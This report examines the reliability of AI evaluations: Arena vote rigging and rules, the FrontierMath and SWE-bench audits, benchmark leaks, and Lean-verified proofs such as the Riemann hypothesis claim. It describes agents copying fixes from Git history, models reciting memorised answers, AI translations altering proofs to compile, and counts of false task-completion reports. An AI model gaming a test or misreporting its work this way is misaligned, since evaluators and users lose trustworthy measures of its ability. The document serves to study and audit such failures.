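The researchers ran these experiments on a copy of 1.7 million past votes to avoid contaminating the real ranking, and they had warned Arena in September 2024. The live site has defences that a simulation can't fully reproduce. Arena screens for bots and limits the votes from each internet address. Since July 2025 it has strengthened two filters, one for conversations in which users try to get a model to reveal its name (less than 4% of votes) and one for heavily repeated questions (about 10%). In September 2025 it began to discard votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

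These measures should stop a careless cheat with one computer, but they may not stop several people who cast a few hundred votes between them and otherwise behave like ordinary visitors. Arena publishes only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can't tell how many rigged votes it catches or misses.

### The rules in late 2026

Meta couldn't have kept its second place under the policy in force in late October 2026. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can download, reach through an API or use in a public service. A developer can have a score published up to two weeks before release, but only if it announces the coming release and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The model must also stay available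 for at least 30 days, and a developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

Private testing continues much as before. Developers can test several variants under anonymous labels, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity. They see the results privately and can withdraw a model at any time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena cap the number of variants and publish every variant's score, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

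Since September 2025 Arena has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release, and it removes the label after "enough fresh votes". Arena had originally promised a label for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, which would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models, since a single private test is enough, but it doesn't specify how many votes are needed to remove the label. Readers therefore can't work out how much of the selection effect is left when the label disappears.

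Arena's rules on how often models are shown and what data developers receive have become vaguer. In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still mentioned "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". The October policy says only that Arena adjusts models' chances of being shown for the sake of the leaderboard's integrity and the users' experience. Arena says its weighting keeps the ratings unbiased however often each model appears. Even if it does, frequently shown models still receive more questions. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered developers samples of up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models. The October policy says that Arena shares conversations with developers but sets no limit.

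On other points, Arena is now easier to check. It publishes its ranking software, a list of retired models and a dated log of changes to its method.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

If two companies disagree about whose chatbot people like better, thousands of blind votes are the best evidence available, as long as the lead is larger than the margin of error. The result applies to the kind of people who visit Arena and the things they ask. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, software developers are overrepresented among those visitors. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of questions also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A bank that wants a model to write to its customers would learn more by asking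 a few hundred of them than from Arena's ranking.

Votes can't settle whether an answer is correct. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may vote for a confident mistake, which then earns as many points as a correct answer. Collecting more votes only measures the same preference more precisely. In the training experiment with Cohere's model, the copy trained most heavily on Arena's conversations more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, but its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

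Arena has tried to make its rankings reflect correctness more closely by using votes from better-informed people. In November 2025 it added a ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of its questions, assuming that people who ask expert questions can judge the replies. This probably helps, although an expert reading two plausible proofs in a hurry can still choose the wrong one.

Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models on how they behave during longer tasks, using signs such as whether the user downloads the finished file or has to correct the model. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. These measures depend less on taste, but Arena has to define each one, and it has already had to rewrite two of them. Its score for recovering from errors on the command line gave no credit to a model that made no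 errors, and its rules sometimes flagged correct commands as failures. After Arena changed the definition on 12 October, many models changed rank. An AI judge now decides which commands failed.

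## Checking the test for errors and leaks

A disputed score may be the result of a faulty test, as with Arena's rule that flagged correct commands as failures. An outsider who reruns such a test perfectly will repeat its mistakes. In 2026 auditors found faults in a large share of the problems in two well-known benchmarks: FrontierMath, which Epoch AI had used to check OpenAI's claim about o3, and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose scores developers routinely quoted when they released a model.

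### What can go wrong

| Fault | Effect on scores | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong, or the question is misstated | Usually too low | Experts solve the problem again |
| The grading program rejects correct solutions | Too low | Experts compare the grading rules with the instructions |
| The grading program accepts incomplete solutions | Too high | Experts inspect solutions that passed |
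| The answers have leaked into training data | Too high | Testers ask the model to recite them, or compare its scores on hidden and public questions |
| The model can score without doing the task | Too high | Testers read the logs of what it did |

A developer with a disappointing score has a reason to look for faults in the test that lower scores, while its critics have a reason to look for faults that raise them. Auditing only the questions a model failed is also one-sided, because it misses any wrong answers that the test marked correct.

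### The FrontierMath audit

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems specially for the benchmark, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. They compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, and promised more reviews and more rewards for people who reported mistakes.

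According to systems-analysis.ru, that estimate came from a sample of only 35 problems, of which two had wrong answers, six lacked a necessary assumption and two were too easy to guess. The "1 in 20" seems to count only the two wrong answers. Two out of 35 is compatible with a true rate of wrong answers anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Counting the six problems with missing assumptions as errors too raises the sample's error rate to 23%, if none of them also had a wrong answer.

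Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7%. By then Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it cautiously assumed a rate of 10%.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI posted a warning on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. It said it would publish new scores only after a thorough human review.

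The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and removed 5. In Tier 4, the hardest, it corrected 12 and removed 7. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch called the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, says Epoch compared the 42% to ImageNet's error rate, but Epoch made that comparison in 2024, about the earlier error rate of 1 in 20.

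Human review was essential because a model that checks an answer key may make the same mistakes as the models taking the test. If Epoch had changed the key whenever an AI disagreed with it, scores would have risen whether or not the AI was right. The final count of 147 faulty problems is higher than the roughly 117 that the AI review had flagged by May, which suggests that the flags were not all false alarms. But Epoch's notices don't give the number of flags that people rejected, so readers can't tell how accurate the AI review was.

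Outsiders also have to trust the corrections, because Epoch has published only twelve of the problems. Keeping the rest private helps prevent leaks, but it also stops other mathematicians from checking them for mistakes.

### Why scores rose and the ranking barely changed

Epoch AI reported that scores were "higher across the board" on the new version and that models ranked in a similar order. The version 1 scores below for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The other figures come from Digital Applied, which took the version 2 scores from the LM Council leaderboard.

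| Model | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 75.6% |

GPT-5.5 Pro overtook Google's system on Tier 4, but it leads by only one problem on the new version. On version 1, Google's system had also run without the computing limits that applied to the other models.

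An error that costs every model the same credit can't change their order. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the problems is faulty and that no model gets credit for any of them. A model that can solve a fraction *s* of sound problems will then score

s × (1 − e)

In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty, so *e* is about 0.427. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 87.7% on the corrected problems, so the simple formula gives an expected score of 50.3% on the original ones. This is close to its actual score of 52.4%, and the extra two points may come from faulty problems on which the model still got credit.

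Every model's score shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, but the scores are useless for measuring how much mathematics a model can do. The gaps shrink too, so a true lead of 20 points becomes 11.5, which chance can hide more easily.

The formula also gives a maximum score of about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3. This casts doubt on how Epoch AI interpreted its pooled runs in October 2025, when 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run. Epoch estimated that this share would level off below 70% with repeated runs, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. Many of those problems were probably faulty instead. The two 57% figures probably match partly by coincidence, since models sometimes get credit for a faulty problem.

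The corrections explain the rise in scores less well on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 Pro's scores correspond to 19 of the 48 hidden problems in version 1 and 32 of the 41 in version 2, an increase of 13, but Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if the model failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, something else must explain at least one more solution, such as different settings or chance variation between runs. Digital Applied rightly warned that such before-and-after differences are only approximate, but it also wrote that GPT-5.5 had nearly doubled its score because the benchmark stopped penalising answers "it had right all along", which explains most of the rise at best.

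A ranking is much less reliable if the faults affect models differently. A model that has memorised a wrong answer key gets credit for its mistakes, while a model that is better at maths loses points for correct answers. A test can also require a detail that its instructions don't mention, which gives an advantage to models that have seen the official solution. OpenAI found this combination of unstated requirements and prior exposure to solutions in SWE-bench Verified.

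### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Each task in SWE-bench comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems with it. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before somebody fixed it, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

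The programmers who made the original fix wrote the hidden tests to check their own code. OpenAI knew this could cause trouble, so in 2024 it hired software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be flawed.

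In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, is to add a feature that uses Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so any solution that gives the function another name fails immediately, however well it works. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features beyond those described. The original fix for one task in the mathematics library SymPy solved three problems, but the description covers only one, and models that solved it failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

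If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. A model that failed those and solved the rest would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10%, which was evidently too low.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model kept failing. Tests that reject correct solutions are one reason a model keeps failing, so it would be wrong to extend the rate to the whole set, which would give 297 flawed tasks. The other 362 tasks probably have far fewer tests with this flaw, because o3 regularly passed them. Some may still have tests that are too easy to pass, which the audit didn't look for.

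OpenAI was also competing on the benchmark it audited. It had created the Verified set, and a company can benefit if people stop using a test that no longer makes its models look good. OpenAI chose which tasks to audit based on o3's failures, which may also have helped it. If a task's tests accepted the way o3 writes code but rejected the way a rival's model does, the task would never have entered the audit. But OpenAI identified some of the flawed tasks by name, and anyone can look up the code and the tests. It also published evidence that its own model had seen answers. Epoch, which doesn't sell models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

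### Leaked answers

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, a detail that seems to have come from the published release notes.

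Flawed questions can therefore reveal leaks, because a model that passes one has probably seen the answer. A model could guess one function name by luck, but it is very unlikely to guess correctly on 31 tasks. If GPT-5.2 needed leaked information for all 31, the leak added about 6 points to its score.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task. It gave GPT-5 the official solution and up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. A second model graded the replies, and for the worst cases another check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its solution when given only the task's identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly from a short hint.

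These examples are convincing evidence that all three companies' models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI went further and said that higher scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark during training. That is plausible, but OpenAI published selected examples and no count of leaked tasks per model, so its evidence doesn't show how many points each company gained from the leaks.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to some of its problems but not others, so Epoch AI can check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on the two groups. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch found neither difference statistically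 significant. The check is rather weak, because only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 were held back. The standard error of the gap there is about 7.5 points, so a leak that raised the score on OpenAI's group by 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Loopholes

An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files by itself, may find the answer during the test even if the answer wasn't in its training data. In 2025 users reported that this could happen on SWE-bench. The benchmark gave the agent an old version of a project's code, along with its history in Git, a system that records changes to code. That history could still include later changes, so an agent could find the human fix there and copy it.

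When Epoch AI prepares a task, it deletes all history after the date of the original problem report so that the agent can't find the fix there. It also cuts off internet access, because the agent could find the same fix online.

Epoch's published scores can't show how much this loophole raised them. Scores rose significantly after Epoch overhauled its test software in February 2026, but it changed the harness, the environments and the token limits at the same time. A better way to measure the effect is to search old logs for commands that displayed later changes and count the successful runs that used them. If few did, the old scores are nearly right.

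### The recommended replacement

In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracted its recommendation.

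This audit started with an automated filter, which read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and studying the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the AI's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks. The true number could be higher, since the engineers never saw the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

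Unlike the February audit, this one also looked for tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI process found it in 4.1%. The engineers were better at noticing undeserved passes, or at least more willing to call them a fault.

Models can evidently pass some of the "broken" tasks. The engineers counted about 180 tasks with mainly other faults, most of which should make a task harder to pass. A model that failed all 180 could score at most 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed dozens of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements or seen the original fixes. OpenAI had found some leaks in SWE-Bench Pro in February, though fewer and milder ones than in SWE-bench Verified.

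### How to correct a benchmark

Once an error is confirmed, someone has to decide what to do about the scores already published. Epoch AI handled this well in January 2026, when it found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems. One was the problem that its grading program had mishandled, and five models gained credit when Epoch regraded it. The other was misstated, so the old solutions couldn't be used. Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. It didn't retest weaker models, but one problem out of 48 could have raised their scores by only about 2 percentage points.

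Epoch also gave the benchmark a new version number and explained the change in a dated log. At the same time, it corrected a misstated public problem but did not change the old scores on that problem, because it uses the public problems only as illustrations. Several models had correctly answered the problem as originally written.

Whoever keeps the log should record changes to the test software as well as the questions, and note whether they are likely to affect scores. Epoch AI does this for SWE-bench Verified. After the February overhaul, it retested the most important models, and its chart now hides results from older versions by default. It also discloses that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, because the others don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The omissions usually matter little, but in the worst case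 leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by 3.2 points.

Epoch AI has kept the first version of FrontierMath online, marked "old", so readers can trace where an earlier score came from. By 17 November, Epoch had listed no further corrections to the second version. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% for o3 are both scores on the first version, so neither can be compared with a score on the corrected problems.

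A difference between versions of the test can look like progress. In April OpenAI reported 39.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and in June Epoch reported 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A reader comparing the two announcements would see a gain of 48 points in two months. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 78%, about 10 points below Claude Fable 5.

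## Checking proofs and other answers that can be verified directly

Some claims about AI can be settled without a benchmark because anyone can check the answer directly. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can take thousands of processors months, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

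A security company published the RSA challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes, as a public test of its encryption. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit (270-digit) number on 19 September. A sceptic can check either result by multiplying the two factors with a computer program, without trusting either man or having access to either agent.

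A month later, a similar check settled an old argument about the *seeds* of the US elliptic-curve standards, the starting numbers behind a widely used kind of encryption. The National Security Agency had supplied them without explanation for a standard dating from 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had announced a bounty for the explanation three years before the check. Searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had taken under half an hour to find the real source, an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

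Valsorda reproduced the result, as he reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would have almost no chance of producing even one. The match therefore establishes where the seeds came from. It also makes a backdoor much less plausible, though that is a judgement about what the agency intended.

Anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof, but a long one may take experts years, and they make mistakes. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check each line.

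### What Lean checks and what people must check

The theorem prover Lean has a small program, the *kernel*, that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Proofs can use anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People used to translate ordinary proofs into formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines written by AI in 11 days.

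Nobody is going to read 13 million lines of Lean code, or needs to if the kernel is sound, but someone still has to read the statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London made this the first of four tests for AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

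Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers satisfy, there would be no cases left to prove, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

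Some statements are too long to check quickly. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, and the formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. His argument is reasonable, since a random mistake would more likely have made the theorem false, but the proof is weaker evidence than having a person read the definitions.

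Readers may also assume that Lean code covers more of a paper than it does. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

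A sound Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating an argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning to make it compile. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem can still be true and proved, but mathematicians who want to build on the written argument have to check it separately.

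Hidden assumptions are easier to find. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and the rest of the file will still compile, or declare the hard part to be an axiom. A single Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any "sorry". Most mathematics in Lean rests on the same three axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice from ordinary set theory, so anything else on the list needs an explanation.

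### A false proof that passed two checkers

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

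The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check certain parts of complicated definitions. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof happened to use an expression that both Nanoda and the kernel accepted.

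Lawrence Paulson, a long-standing developer of proof software, was unimpressed by the second checker, writing in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought the second checker was useful, because a false proof had needed two different bugs to succeed. Bailey had also fixed nanoda's bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, but Kumar was using a week-old version of nanoda.

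De Moura has the better argument, provided that people use up-to-date checkers. Independent checkers had had few chances to catch a false proof, because so few had ever got past a kernel. But a second checker helps only if its design is separate from the kernel's. A third checker, lean4lean, contained the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

By October Lean came with four extra checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean checker written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. As long as ordinary set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method can't accept a contradiction. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so another checker, con-ron, repeats the method in the programming language Rust.

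Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The official kernel checks that consistency proof, and people can run nanoda as well, so using con-leche to check a proof that also comes from Claude is less circular than it may sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

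### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, except the known "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, this would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Mathlib's version also excludes s = 1, because the true function is infinite there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

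*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported this statement more than a year and a half before Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced his result, so nobody wrote the statement to suit the proof.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a short note and a 14-part Lean archive, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he drafted a prose version with Claude that ran past 250,000 pages, and chose not to publish it. Volunteers counted about 17 million lines of code with no comments. The archive also proves the corresponding statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. In September, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had noted that mathematicians were starting to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up.

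Outsiders began to check the archive at once. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his progress that day, along with the logs. These are the checks that Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed as finished by the evening:

| Finished, 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
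| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel rechecks every file | Accepted |
| 19:05 | Nanoda checks the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Con-leche checks the exported proof | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Con-leche compares the theorems with the intended statements | All five match |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean checks every file | Accepted, five files only after a rerun with a higher step limit |

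Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. An older version of con-leche couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one of the definitions, but the newer version accepted it. Sutherland used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run these checks on Anthropic's claim. But he published the exported proof with its checksums, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks without Claude.

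The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four tests:

- The statement is correct. It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
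- The code proves the right theorem. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that.
- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, where malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

The statement came slightly before some of the checks had finished. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file in the archive but was still checking the exported copy. Buzzard was waiting for the official comparison tool to finish. Several other checkers already agreed, so there was little reason to expect a different answer.

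The remaining doubt soon became irrelevant. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. He had also checked the long version on his university's computers.

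Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can check Robin's inequality instead. This upper limit on the sum of a number's divisors is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and volunteers derived it by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof. Its statement needs no complex numbers or zeta function, so there is much less to get wrong. According to Maier, the result had passed the full official comparison by 22 November.

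The theorem is therefore proved. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". That standard would rule out most published mathematics, since referees overlook errors that a kernel would catch. The association also complained that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. That complaint is much harder to dismiss, because Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

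Proofs that haven't been formalized can be slow to check. The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems with the help of AI models. The draft has the explanations that Alpöge's archive lacks, but a computer can't simply accept or reject it.

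Rubinstein is trying to write a readable account of Alpöge's proof. He wrote his 265-page draft of 22 November with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical language but proves none of them outright.

### The million-dollar prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute made no decision about the prize in its statement of 4 December. It acknowledged that it had devised the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it still considers a slow evaluation valuable.

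Alpöge plans to write the proof up properly but hasn't yet published it in a refereed outlet. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2022 rules, the two-year wait for the prize begins only when he does. If a journal published the proof at the start of 2027, he couldn't receive the prize before 2029. The institute alone would then decide whether mathematicians had generally accepted the proof.

The wait is presumably meant partly to give people time to find mistakes, and Lean has made that largely unnecessary here. Two years may still be a short time to turn 17 million lines, or even 76,000, into something that people can teach. The institute must also decide who deserves the credit. Its rules cover this, but the people who wrote them probably didn't imagine sharing credit with software. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's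 president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided".

### When experts read the proof

Experts can judge whether an idea is new and whether it will be useful elsewhere, which Lean can't check. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. When OpenAI announced its result on this problem in May 2026, nine mathematicians commented on it, including Thomas Bloom, who had denounced the company's mistaken Erdős announcement seven months earlier. His support is more convincing than a friendly colleague's because he had already shown that he would criticise OpenAI in public.

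However, OpenAI published the comments with its announcement, and a company that collects reviews this way can leave out the unflattering ones. Readers have to rely on the commenters' reputations and on the proof itself, which other mathematicians can study. Expert judgement is also necessary when a proof has practical consequences. For example, a panel of cryptographers assessed Anthropic's machine-checked results on lattice cryptography.

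The choice of graders caused an argument at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The exam has six problems worth seven points each, and graders can give partial credit for incomplete proofs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. The Olympiad's official coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers and required them to agree.

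Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which weren't public, and that losing one point would have meant silver. He worked for a competitor of OpenAI, but he was right about the medal. OpenAI's graders might have forgiven a small gap for which the coordinators would have deducted a point, so the official marks are better evidence for an exact score.

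The difference matters less for the claim that the model could solve the problems. OpenAI published the model's proofs, so any mathematician could check them for mistakes, regardless of who graded them first. If the company had announced only the score, readers would have had to trust the three graders it chose.

### How much of the work the AI did

Checking a proof or the factors of an RSA number can show that the answer is correct, but not whether a person or a program found it. In 2025, Gregor Dolinar, president of the International Mathematical Olympiad, said the organisers could confirm that proofs were correct, but not how much computing power a company had used, whether people had helped, or whether the result was repeatable.

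Alpöge's proof is a difficult case because he is an expert who worked closely with the model. By his own account, he guided Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then outpaced him. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate, over the whole numbers, a technique that had worked in a simpler setting. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) calls Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting AI to prove new theorems. The blogger, a number theorist, doesn't know how much of his success comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both.

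An earlier attempt provides a rough baseline. In August, Anthropic described what happened when staff asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't do it then, but it found a new result about the zeta function. By November, Alpöge and Claude had resolved the hypothesis. Alpöge's contribution may explain the success, but he was also using an unreleased version of Claude, and nobody has published a comparison that separates the two effects.

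A result from a single prompt is easier to credit to the model. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from one prompt. Even then, somebody chose the problem and perhaps the approach. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. In its paper, OpenAI cites their work and acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

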